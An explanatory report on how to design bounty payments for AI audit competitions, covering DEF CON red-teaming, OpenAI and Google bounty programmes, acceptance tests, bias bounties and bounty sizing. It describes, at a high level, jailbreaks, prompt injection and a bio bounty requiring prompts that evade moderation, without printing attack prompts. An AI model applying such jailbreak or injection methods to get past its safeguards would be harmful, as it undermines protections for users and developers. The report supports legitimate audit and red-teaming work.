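# Mechanism design for bounty payments in AI audit competitions

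## What an AI audit competition is and who gets paid

In an AI audit competition, someone responsible for an AI model offers money to outsiders who find flaws in it. The principal runs the competition, sets the rules and pays; it is usually the model's developer, but sometimes a regulator or a funder. An auditor is any person, team or AI agent that examines the model and submits results. A finding is an auditor's claim that the model has a specific flaw, together with the evidence for it. The bounty is the money the principal offers, and if the principal fixes the total in advance and divides it among the winners, that total is the pot. Writing the payment rule is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

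*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "flaw" broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Under this definition, a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb has a flaw, and so does one that invents court cases for a lawyer who asked in good faith.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems, on the grounds that outsiders had too little incentive to report them and no formal process for doing so. A year later, Twitter awarded $7,000 to people who identified harms in its image-cropping system. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reported that the contest was billed as the industry's first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,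 2026) proposes a different arrangement for leading developers, in which a third party with deep access to non-public information verifies a company's safety claims. Entrants in an open competition mostly see only what the principal chooses to show them, and they have no contract that pays for their time.

### From announcement to payment

A competition's announcement states what auditors may attack and how much they can win. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, for instance, names the model and the one application in scope. Entrants must find a single prompt that gets the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering its moderation. The program offers $25,000 to the first person to succeed. Only vetted applicants may enter, and they must agree to secrecy.

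Generative Red Team 2 was a two-day event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by the people who judged the entries, describes a $10,000 prize pool for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers published a model card, a document stating what the model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious for the model to meet. A finding had to show that the model fell short of the card. Judges applied a rubric covering whether the problem mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation.

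Over the two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports. The software logged every prompt and output so that nobody could present only the runs in which the model had failed. The panel treated each report as a small peer review and started with the checks that took the least effort. It returned most reports at that stage, typically because they showed one bad answer rather than a systematic failure.

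During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt while still paying $500 for a demonstrated pattern. Participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants, and by the end of that day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated at first that the panel refused his single prompts, and later that it stopped paying for jailbreaks, but he learned to build the larger demonstrations and left with $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the panel paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, though they also say those payments led to the surge in jailbreak submissions.

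### Three formats

The oldest of the common formats is the standing bounty, in which the principal keeps an offer open indefinitely and pays for each finding it accepts. Google runs its software programmes this way and publishes a table of maximum rewards by type and tier of vulnerability. Its engineers triage each report, merge those with the same underlying cause and settle the final amount (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*). Auditors know roughly what a finding is worth before they start, but the principal does not know in advance how much it will pay out over the year.

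In a time-limited contest with a fixed pot, the sponsor knows its total payout from the first day, but an entrant's pay depends on how everyone else does. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model it had just released for anyone to download. According to Infosecurity Magazine, entrants had three weeks to submit up to five distinct issues, and a panel then scored them on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Turkmenportal reported that ten winning teams would get $50,000 each. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) put the field at over 5,900 participants. Software audit contests often divide the pot by finding instead of by team. Runtime Verification, an audit firm that sells a rival service, points out that auditors who report the same bug split its prize, so a common minor bug can pay each of them less than a dollar.

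On a leaderboard with ranked prizes, the principal scores entrants continuously and pays them by rank. In the red-team challenge run by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, the organisers break ties first by success rate, then by who submitted their last successful task earlier. Failed attempts carry no penalty. Much of the theory of leaderboards comes from a related kind of contest, in which entrants improve a shared piece of code or a proof. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) examines five such contests, two of which pay by rank.

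Real competitions mix the formats. The DEF CON event paid fixed sums per finding, like a standing bounty, but from a limited pool, like a contest. It also paid a bonus for the greatest body of work.

### What the principal cannot see

In any format, the principal sees a report but not how long the auditor worked on it. A skilled auditor may search for a week and find nothing because there was nothing to find, while somebody else stumbles on a serious flaw in ten minutes. Wang and colleagues attribute the loose link between effort and pay in bug bounties to differences in skill, to luck, and to uncertainty about whether a bug exists and how long it would take to discover. Paying for time is hardly an option, because auditors can claim any number of hours. Paying for results leaves some diligent auditors with nothing. It also makes a competition without findings hard to interpret, since the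 model may be sound or nobody may have looked very hard. Even when auditors work hard, the principal has little control over which parts they examine. Runtime Verification argues that contest auditors look for the severe bugs they specialise in and then move on, so unpromising parts of the code may go unreviewed.

The quality of a report is also hidden, because a plausible but false report can look like a true one until someone spends time checking it. The database company Turso, which retired its bounty in May 2026, estimated that a worthless submission took perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* Automated checking did not work well with the models of 2025. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and a smaller classifier on 9,942 published reports from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties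 for many companies, and found that they did well on valid reports but often failed to recognise invalid ones. The study also found that human reviewers sometimes treated similar reports differently, which may reflect the reporter's reputation as much as the content.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) combines both problems in one small model. A solver produces answers and an auditor decides whether to check them. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, receives a penalty for a false alarm, and bears the direct cost of each check, which must be smaller than the reward. The model describes AI training, so the payments are training rewards, not dollars, but in both settings the principal cannot buy safety directly and can only set payments and accept the behaviour they induce. Most bounty programmes set only the reward for a catch and typically don't penalise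 false alarms.

### A worked example and four terms

Suppose a principal pays $5,000 for every accepted finding. A real finding has only a 60% chance of acceptance, because reviewers sometimes judge it too minor or fail to reproduce it. A worthless finding has a 2% chance, which is the false acceptance rate. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. On average, submitting a real finding earns the auditor 0.6 × $5,000 = $3,000, and submitting a worthless one earns 0.02 × $5,000 = $100.

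Auditors take part only if they expect to gain at least as much as the search costs them, a condition called the participation constraint. An auditor with a one-in-ten chance of finding a real flaw that pays $3,000 expects to earn $300, and so won't take part if the search costs $400. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a crowd looking for a single object and proves that, in every equilibrium, each person searches only if their private cost is below some threshold.

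A rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each auditor's best strategy. The example rule is not, because a worthless report earns $100 on average and staying silent earns nothing. A budget limit caps total payments regardless of what auditors submit. With $100,000, the principal can pay for twenty accepted findings, so it could not keep a promise to pay for every accepted finding if there were more than twenty.

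The fourth term, "proper scoring rule", matters when auditors state how confident they are. It is a formula that scores a stated probability so that auditors get the best expected score by stating their true belief. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An auditor who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

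The example also shows the central conflict in paying for audits. Suppose each real finding of a certain kind of flaw costs a skilled auditor $4,000 of work. At a $5,000 bounty, a real finding earns $3,000 on average, so the auditor loses money. At $10,000, it earns $6,000 and the work is profitable. But the same increase raises the average payment for a worthless report from $100 to $200. Someone who can generate one a minute was already well paid at the original bounty, since a hundred reports take less than two hours and earn $10,000 on average. A larger bounty therefore attracts these people along with skilled auditors, and does not by itself separate the two groups.

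There is decent evidence that larger bounties attract skilled researchers. After Google more than tripled its top reward in July 2024, Wang and colleagues observed more high-value bugs, partly from a small group of very productive newcomers, though they caution that outside events could have contributed. The evidence that larger bounties also attract poor reports is more circumstantial. Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme on 1 October 2026 because of a surge of automated submissions, the vast majority invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* quotes the founder of the software project curl as saying he ended its bounty in January 2026 "to remove the incentive for people to submit poorly researched reports". Neither case shows that a larger bounty brings proportionally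 more invalid reports. The 2024 Google data cannot settle the question because the study counted only confirmed vulnerabilities. It did find that the number of first-time submitters per month stayed about the same after the increase, but that was before AI tools made plausible reports easy to write.

### Borrowed theory, and where it fits badly

No published model seems to cover the size of the bounty, the number of winners and auditors' own stakes together for AI audits. The theory comes from economic studies of software bug bounties, the theory of contests, and work on forecasting competitions, which supplies the scoring rules. Each was developed for a somewhat different problem. Traditional contest theory typically deals with how to get the most total effort out of the entrants, and studies of crowdsourcing contests deal with how to elicit the best single entry. Gersbach and colleagues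 study how to maximise the chance that somebody finds the object being searched for, which is closer to the purpose of an audit. But in their model nobody can claim to have found an object that is not there, so it does not address the problem of worthless reports.

An AI model can give a harmful answer to a prompt on one run and refuse the same prompt on the next, so a single failure may reflect a systematic flaw or chance. Ordinary software has this problem to a much smaller degree. Zanolini and Le show how misleading one noisy comparison can be. When they compared training runs before and after a change that only renamed a variable, a check with one run on each side accepted the change as an improvement 8 times in 20. They studied training code, so applying the result to audits is an inference, but a principal who pays for a jailbreak after seeing it work once runs the same kind of risk.

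Severity is also harder to determine. The DEF CON judges found that the harm in an answer could depend on why the user had asked, and that material illegal or taboo in one country may be legal or even celebrated in another. A shared scale would help, but Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their categories of flaw and harm do not correspond to one another.

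Organisers also have to decide what counts as one flaw. Google's engineers can merge two software reports once they trace them to the same fault. With a language model, many differently worded prompts may exploit a single weakness, and often nobody knows the cause. At DEF CON, the judges found that many of the reports directly or indirectly reflected one setting. The organisers had configured OLMo's safety filter to ask the model again with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. A principal who paid for every working prompt would have paid for the same flaw many times.

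## Deciding which submissions earn a payment

The test that decides which submissions earn a bounty is as much a part of the payment rule as the dollar amount, because auditors work towards whatever the test rewards. An auditor submits a claim and the evidence for it. The principal checks these against fresh runs of the model, against data the auditor has not seen, or with the help of a judge, and then decides whether to pay. The principal can err by rejecting a real finding or by accepting a worthless one.

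### What auditors submit and how the principal checks it

McGregor and colleagues argue from the DEF CON event that nobody can show a model departs from its purpose unless its developer has stated that purpose. Many claims also fail before anyone looks at the evidence, because the principal has declared that kind of flaw out of scope. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that more than a third had no disclosure policy. Vulnerabilities defined by traditional security goals were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucination (facts the model has invented).

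Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version failed and whether the reporter reached it through a website, an API or someone else's product. Most of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The forms range from 7 fields to 53. A long form speeds up checking but discourages reporters. Besides slowing checking, a short form probably causes some wrong rejections, because a principal that tests the wrong version may fail to reproduce a real flaw.

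Rerunning the prompts can check a claim about a model's outputs, but only while the same model still exists. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. A held-out set, which is data that auditors haven't seen, is useful where each test case has a known right answer. Most other claims need a judge. The DEF CON panel found automated scoring more confusing than useful, and in spot checks it found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. It also had to consult legal experts and work out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous.

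### Two errors and the base rate

The previous section assumed that a real finding has a 60% chance of acceptance and a worthless one a 2% chance. How much money the principal loses to that 2% error rate depends on how many worthless submissions arrive. Suppose auditors send in 50 real findings and 1,000 worthless ones, and each accepted submission earns $5,000. On average, the principal pays for 30 real findings and 20 worthless ones. It spends $250,000, of which $100,000, or 40%, goes to worthless submissions.

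If a competition receives R real and W worthless submissions, and accepts a fraction b of the real ones and a fraction a of the worthless ones, the wasted share of the money is aW / (aW + bR). The next table varies only a, the false acceptance rate.

| False acceptance rate | Worthless submissions paid | Total paid | Share wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | $175,000 | 14% |
| 1% | 10 | $200,000 | 25% |
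| 2% | 20 | $250,000 | 40% |
| 5% | 50 | $400,000 | 63% |
| 10% | 100 | $650,000 | 77% |

To keep waste to 10%, the principal would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.33%. The number of worthless submissions matters just as much as the rate. If 5,000 arrive instead of 1,000, the principal using the 2% test pays for 100 of them and the wasted share rises to 77%, even though the judges are no less accurate. This is why tools that make plausible reports easy to write can make a previously adequate test inadequate, and why some programmes charge for submissions.

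A second check helps a great deal and takes little work, because the principal applies it only to the 50 submissions that passed the first. If a second judge has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, 18 real findings and on average 0.4 worthless ones survive. But 12 more real findings go unpaid, and a skilled auditor expects $1,800 for a real finding instead of $3,000. The principal could restore the $3,000 by raising the bounty to about $8,300. A worthless submission would then earn about $3 on average, down from $100. The assumption of independent mistakes is generous, though, because a report fluent enough to fool one judge may well fool the next, particularly if both are copies of the same AI model.

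Rechecking the rejections for real findings takes much more work, because the 20 that the first judge wrongly rejected are mixed in with 980 worthless submissions.

The same arithmetic affects the choice of judge. The AI models in *From Reviewers' Lens* did well on valid reports and poorly on invalid ones. When worthless submissions outnumber real ones twenty to one, a principal would do better with a judge that rarely accepts worthless reports, even if it misses some real findings. All these figures are assumptions, and McGregor and colleagues do not estimate how often their panel paid for something worthless. An organiser could measure that rate by mixing known worthless reports in with the others and counting how many the judges accept.

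### An acceptance test without judges

A computer can do the whole check for one kind of flaw, which is when a model performs worse on some group than it could have. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) study this flaw in a model that makes predictions with known right answers, such as whether a person has a job. The loss of the existing model, f, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong its predictions are on average. If the loss counts mistakes, it is the error rate.

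The auditor submits two pieces of software. The first, g, takes any case and returns 1 if the case belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The second, h, is a replacement model for that group. The pair is a (μ, Δ)-certificate of sub-optimality if it meets two conditions:

- the group makes up at least a fraction μ of the population;
- on the group, h's average loss is lower than f's by at least Δ.

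To be accepted, a submission must have a product μΔ of at least ε, a cutoff that the principal chooses. Either a small improvement on a large group or a large improvement on a smaller group can pass. Suppose f makes mistakes on 20% of loan applicants overall and on 30% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. An auditor submits an h that makes mistakes on 20% of the group. Then μ, the group's share of applicants, is 0.1 and Δ, the reduction in the group's error rate, is 0.1, so the product is 0.01.

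After accepting the pair, the principal uses h for members of the group and f for everybody else, which lowers the overall loss by at least μΔ (from 20% to 19% in the example). Since the loss can't fall below zero and every accepted update removes at least ε, the number of updates can't exceed the starting loss divided by ε. With a starting loss of 20% and a cutoff of 0.01, that allows at most 20 updates. Whatever the starting loss, the limit is never more than 1/ε, or 100. This also solves the budget problem. If the principal pays in proportion to μΔ, at $10,000 for each percentage point of overall loss removed, it never owes more than $200,000, however many people take part.

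The principal can't observe the whole population, so it estimates μΔ on a held-out set and accepts the pair if the estimate is at least 3ε/4. With enough data, every estimate is within ε/4 of the true value. An accepted pair then has a true value of at least ε/2, and the principal never rejects a pair whose true value is above ε. It may accept or reject pairs in between. Since an accepted update may remove as little as ε/2, the limit on the number of updates doubles to 2/ε.

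These guarantees hold for all submissions at once with high probability. A human panel with a 2% false acceptance rate makes five times as many false acceptances when it receives five times as many worthless reports. Here the principal can set the probability of even one false acceptance in advance and collect enough data to meet it.

Reusing the same held-out set would normally be a problem, because each verdict reveals a little about the hidden data and an auditor could use thousands of verdicts to fit submissions to it. Here, auditors see only "accepted" or "rejected", and at most 2/ε submissions can ever be accepted. The proof therefore has to cover relatively few possible histories of verdicts, so the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

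The number of held-out cases needed also grows with the cube of 1/ε. For 10,000 submissions, a cutoff of ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires roughly 840 million. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention a refinement that would cut this about tenfold. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and much less data may be enough in practice, but a principal with an ordinary test set can't claim the guarantee for a cutoff that small.

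### Why cherry-picked examples fail

An auditor who has collected fifty of a model's worst mistakes could write a g that selects exactly those fifty. On data the auditor has never seen, that g would select almost nobody, so μ would be close to zero and the submission would fail. To pass, g has to describe a kind of case that also appears in new data, and the average improvement has to hold across everyone it selects.

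Globus-Harris and colleagues defend requiring auditors to supply h, although this looks like the developer's job, because a working h proves that the error was avoidable. For example, an auditor can truthfully report that a face recognition model does badly on blurry images, but no model could do much better. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that a real programme could offer tools that build g and h from examples an auditor picks out, so that people without machine learning skills could take part.

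Improving the model on one group can also make it worse on an overlapping group. So whenever the principal accepts an update, the algorithm checks whether any earlier version of the model did better on a group already reported. If so, it goes back to that version for that group. These repairs count towards the same limit of 2/ε.

### What happened when students tried it

In spring 2022, 83 students in 36 teams tried a simplified version in a class at the University of Pennsylvania. Each team improved its own copy of a model trained on census data. Teams could see held-out errors even for rejected updates, so this version lacked the protection against overfitting. The best-performing teams combined automated searches with their own ideas about which groups to examine. Purely automated approaches did worse, and Globus-Harris and colleagues take this as a reason to involve people.

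One of the most successful teams reduced its model's error from 27.96% to 16.68% in fifteen updates. The first two updates were for men and women, who together make up the whole population, and they brought the error down to 16.98%, which is 97% of the total improvement. The other thirteen groups fit the term "bias bounty" better, including people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business. Under proportional payment, this team would have earned nearly all its money for replacing a weak model and very little for finding neglected groups. A principal who wants teams to find neglected groups should probably start from a model that is already good.

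*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, run in 2023, that did start from a fairly good model. In it, 45 student teams competed to improve a shared model that predicted income, and each submission was checked automatically against hidden validation data. Teams earned points in proportion to the error they removed, but no money. They made 6,914 submissions, of which 3,137 came from one team that had automated a brute-force search, and only twenty passed. The automatic check handled more submissions than a human panel could have read in a month, but the organisers had to cope with denial-of-service attacks, in which a flood of requests overloads a server. The shared model finished with a squared error of 17,010, slightly lower than the best team's 17,012.

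Neither trial tested whether the rule holds up when real money is at stake. The second also relied partly on trust, because the raw data was public. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues told students not to look it up and could inspect their code for signs that they had.

### Flaws this format cannot express

The test measures performance on the principal's own data, so it misses flaws caused by collecting the wrong data. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a model may look accurate for a group only because the group's members in the dataset are unrepresentative. A model may also do badly because nobody recorded the information needed to predict well for that group, in which case no h built from the existing data can do better. They note that if a group's error stays high despite many auditors' efforts, the principal at least learns where to collect more data.

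The framework also defines fairness as the model doing as well as possible on each group, so a large gap in performance between two groups is not a flaw if nobody can improve the model on either.

Most of the flaws in an audit of a language model don't fit this framework at all. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon involves no group of people and no table of right answers, and the auditor has no replacement model to offer. One could define g as a detector for a class of prompts and h as a model that refuses them, but judges would still have to decide which refusals are correct. The parts of the framework that do carry over, by inference, are the hidden test cases and the requirement to describe a whole class of failures.

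### Reproducibility thresholds

When an attack works only some of the time, a principal can require that it succeed in a minimum share of runs. OpenAI's (2026) safety bug bounty, opened in March, requires a success rate of at least 50% for prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes over someone else's AI agent.

Requiring an attack to succeed in a minimum share of repeated runs filters out attacks that rarely work. Suppose the principal runs each submitted attack ten times and pays if it works at least five times. A prompt that works one time in ten passes about 0.2% of the time, whereas a single-run test would accept it 10% of the time. The rule is less reliable near the threshold. An attack that works 40% of the time still passes 37% of tests, and one that works half the time fails 38% of them. With a hundred runs and a threshold of fifty successes, the 40% attack passes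 only about 3% of the time.

Whether 50% is the right bar depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can usually try again, and an attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries. A high bar makes more sense when each victim's agent reads the planted text only once, though the attacker can still target many victims.

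The rule works worst for rare, severe failures. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from mistakes that matter only in bulk to "not-even-once" failures, where a single instance is unacceptable. A spam filter that misses one email has no flaw worth reporting, but a model that gives usable instructions for a biological weapon once in a thousand attempts has a serious one. A 50% rule would reject a report of that flaw almost every time. OpenAI's programme avoids part of this problem by requiring reports of other harmful actions by its agents to show plausible and material harm instead.

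Organizers could instead pay in proportion to measured frequency times severity. Suppose one attack works in 60% of runs and does $100 of damage each time, while another works once in a thousand runs and does $1 million. The expected damage per attempt is $60 for the first and $1,000 for the second. Under a 50% success threshold, the first earns the full bounty and the second earns nothing. If payment were based on expected damage, the second would earn almost seventeen times as much as the first.

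This is fairer on average but hard to carry out. In a test of 1,000 runs, the rare attack has a 37% chance of never working and a 26% chance of working twice or more, so the auditor's pay would depend heavily on luck. The principal would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work once. Severity is even harder to estimate. Deciding what counted as harm at DEF CON often took judgement, and here any error in the estimate directly changes the payment.

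The bias bounty also pays by frequency times magnitude, so it has the same problem. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, a group that makes up one case in a thousand can never produce a μΔ above 0.001, however bad the model's mistakes on it are. With a cutoff of 0.01, the principal would reject every finding about that group.

Complete logs, like those kept at DEF CON, partly solve this problem. A judge can see from them that a failure happened and how many attempts it took, so the principal doesn't have to reproduce a one-in-a-thousand failure to believe in it. The principal could then apply the frequency threshold only to ordinary flaws and accept a single logged instance of any flaw on a short published list of catastrophic ones. Auditors would have a reason to run the model thousands of times looking for catastrophic flaws, which is probably what the principal wants.

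### The principal's temptation to reject

The mistakes discussed so far were honest, but the principal also has a reason to reject valid findings dishonestly. By the time it decides whether to pay, it has read the report and can fix the flaw either way. Rejecting a valid finding saves it $5,000 and may spare it some embarrassment. Economists call this a commitment problem. The principal would gain from a believable promise to pay, because the promise attracts good auditors, but once it has the work, it would rather not keep that promise.

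Rejecting a valid report is easier to defend when the report concerns an AI system than when it concerns conventional software. A software company has trouble denying a bug that crashes its program every time. Cattell and colleagues warn that AI developers might reject valid reports by asserting that the system is working within its normal error rate, a claim outsiders can't verify. But a report can also look damning when it shows only ordinary error, and an outsider often can't tell whether a rejection is justified. Piao and colleagues list disputes over severity as a well-documented source of frustration among bug hunters generally.

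If auditors expect the principal to accept 40% of real findings instead of 60%, the expected payment for a real finding falls from $3,000 to $2,000, and auditors whose work costs more than $2,000 leave. People who send worthless reports lose nothing, because their chance of acceptance is still 2%. A company that runs a bounty for years may resist the temptation to accept fewer real findings because it has a reputation to protect, but the organiser of a single competition has less to lose.

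If the principal must pay out a fixed pot in full, it has much less reason to reject valid findings, because rejecting one only moves money to another auditor. At DEF CON, the panel, which included the model's own developers, left about a quarter of the prize pool unspent. Nothing suggests that it withheld money unfairly, but a rule that lets the principal keep unspent money still gives it a motive to reject valid findings.

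Published criteria help because auditors can cite them. Cattell and colleagues propose longer model cards that state a model's intent and scope in enough detail to settle whether a behaviour violates them. The principal must also not change the criteria while auditors are working. One DEF CON participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and that its model card could be read as supporting this use. The panel changed the card to rule out legal advice. That was sensible at an event meant to improve the documentation, but a less scrupulous principal could make the same kind of change to put a valid finding out of scope. A simple safeguard is to judge each submission by the criteria in force when it arrived.

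A principal can also commit itself to a test. Before the competition opens, it fixes the model version, the held-out cases, the number of runs and the cutoff. It then publishes a cryptographic hash of the files it is keeping hidden. The hash is a short string computed from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them. After the competition, the principal releases the files so that auditors can check them against the hash and recompute the verdicts. Nobody seems to have tried this in an AI audit, and it suits only flaws that a computer can check. Once released, the test cases also can't be reused as secret tests.

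Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel for the remaining disputes. They model it on the system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities. A reporter who disagrees with the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in one of its projects, for example, can appeal to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the catalogue. DEF CON had a milder version, in which volunteers took the participants' side in discussions with the panel and helped participants bring their reports up to standard.

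Outside judges don't save money by rejecting a submission, but they know less about the model than its developers do and may need confidential details to tell a flaw from normal error. If the principal chooses and pays them, they also have some reason to please it. A panel of outside judges is too slow and costly for a thousand submissions, so it makes most sense to use one only for appeals. The competition would still need a way to stop people who submit worthless reports from appealing every rejection.

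## How large the bounty must be

A bounty has to cover the cost of searching, which varies between auditors. Someone who already has the right tools may need an afternoon, while a newcomer may need two weeks. A larger bounty attracts auditors with higher costs, but because they all compete for the same money, each new entrant makes searching a little less attractive for the others.

### The entry threshold

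In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach and colleagues turn this into a formula. Their model has one flaw, which certainly exists, and n auditors who can search for it. Each auditor knows their own cost of searching but only the probability distribution of the others' costs, where F(c) is the probability that an auditor's cost is at most c. An auditor who searches finds the flaw with probability q, whatever the others do. The principal pays the bounty, V, to a randomly chosen auditor among those who found the flaw. Auditors decide only whether to search, not how hard.

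Auditors then search if their cost is at or below a threshold, c*. An auditor exactly at the threshold breaks even, so

c* = V × [1 − (1 − qF(c*))ⁿ] / [nF(c*)]

The right-hand side is what a searching auditor expects to win. Each auditor searches with probability F(c*), and so finds the flaw with probability qF(c*). The numerator is therefore the chance that at least one of the n auditors finds it, and the denominator is the expected number of searchers. If anyone finds the flaw, exactly one searcher is paid, and each is equally likely at the outset to be that one, so dividing the numerator by the denominator gives each searcher's chance of winning. The threshold appears on both sides because a higher threshold brings in more searchers, which lowers what each one expects to win.

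Take two auditors who each have a 50% chance of finding the flaw if they search, and whose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10,000. The formula gives these results:

| Bounty | Highest cost at which an auditor searches | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Expected outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,444 | 40% | $3,951 |
| $20,000 | $8,000 | 64% | $12,800 |
| $26,667 | $10,000 | 75% | $20,000 |

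Doubling the bounty from $10,000 to $20,000 more than triples the expected outlay. The principal spends about $8,850 more to raise the chance that a flaw is found by 24 percentage points, or roughly $36,000 for each additional flaw found. The extra flaws are expensive because the principal also pays the higher bounty to auditors who would have searched for the lower one. At $20,000, the expected outlay is $12,800, of which half covers the auditors' search costs and half is their profit. The principal can't avoid this by paying each auditor just enough to make searching worthwhile, since it doesn't know their costs.

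The best bounty depends on how much finding the flaw is worth to the principal. In this example, it is about $8,900 if finding the flaw is worth $20,000 and about $19,000 if it is worth $50,000. Raising the bounty above $26,667 has no effect, because both auditors already search. These figures assume that the principal always pays. If auditors expect the principal to dismiss four in ten real flaws as too minor, it must offer about $16,700 to have the same effect as a $10,000 bounty that is always paid.

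Inviting more auditors also raises the chance of finding the flaw, up to a limit. Suppose costs run from $2,500 to $12,500 and the bounty is $10,000. Ten auditors then find the flaw 48% of the time and a hundred find it 74% of the time, but the chance never exceeds 80%, however many are invited. As more auditors are invited, those with higher costs drop out, and the expected number who search levels off at about three. A $20,000 bounty would raise the limit to about 98%. Gersbach and colleagues also give an example in which going from two auditors to four lowers the chance of success slightly, from 31% to 29%, because nearly all auditors have high costs and the extra competition discourages them from searching. Under mild conditions, this can't happen if the flaw is hard enough to find.

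In a very large crowd, the best bounty depends on the cost of the cheapest search. For a flaw worth $50,000 that each searcher has a 50% chance of finding, the best bounty is about $12,800 if the cheapest search costs $2,500, and about $2,300 if it costs $250. So if AI agents make searching much cheaper, principals may be able to offer less per flaw, although this is an inference from a model in which nobody submits worthless reports.

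### What happened when Google raised its rewards

The best evidence on how auditors respond to larger bounties comes from Google's main bounty programme for software. In July 2024, Google raised the programme's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for the most sensitive targets (Tier 0) went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues studied 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes that had kept their rewards at similar levels.

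The study measured how bug discovery responded to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in bugs found per month divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 1 means that the number of bugs found per month grew in proportion to pay.

| Type of bug | Bugs per month | Average reward paid | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
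| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0 bugs the elasticity was 7.24, with a wide interval of 2.2 to 32.4 because these bugs had been so rare. Judging by the published figures, they went from about one every three months to more than three a month.

The overall elasticity is low, and the extra bugs were expensive. Google's monthly spending on these rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each additional bug cost about $11,500, and each additional report of exceptional quality cost about $16,800. As in the two-auditor example, most of the increase went to higher payments for bugs that researchers would probably have reported anyway.

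These elasticities are rough, partly because the average reward depends on which bugs researchers find. In the two comparison programmes, the average rose by 76% even though the reward tables hardly changed. When researchers shift towards bugs with higher rewards, the average rises even if posted rewards stay the same, which makes the overall elasticity look lower than the true response to posted rewards.

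The evidence that the raise caused the change is strongest for Tier 0. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one in Tier 0 bugs, but not in the total number of bugs. When they excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the programme's reports, the increase in the total disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports remained.

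After the raise, researchers who were already taking part found more Tier 0 bugs and wrote more exceptional reports. They seem to have moved their effort away from middling targets, since the share of bugs in Tier 2 fell by about half. Most of the productive newcomers did not come from Google's other programmes, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some may have switched from other companies' bounties. They distinguish professionals, who go where the pay is best, from incidental researchers, who report a bug they happened to notice and hardly respond to a larger reward.

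If some of the newcomers left other companies' programmes, some of Google's gain came from those companies, and an AI developer that raised its bounties at the same time as its competitors would gain less than Google did. No comparable study of AI audits seems to exist. Still, the Google results suggest putting extra money into bounties for the most serious flaws, because raising every bounty mostly means paying more for the same reports.

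### Why rare flaws need larger bounties

The number of Tier 0 bugs tapered off later in 2025, although the higher rewards were still in place. Wang and colleagues suggest that these bugs may have become harder to find after researchers had found so many in late 2024. Similarly, as an AI model improves, an auditor who examines some part of its behaviour should be less likely to find anything, so the same bounty should attract less searching.

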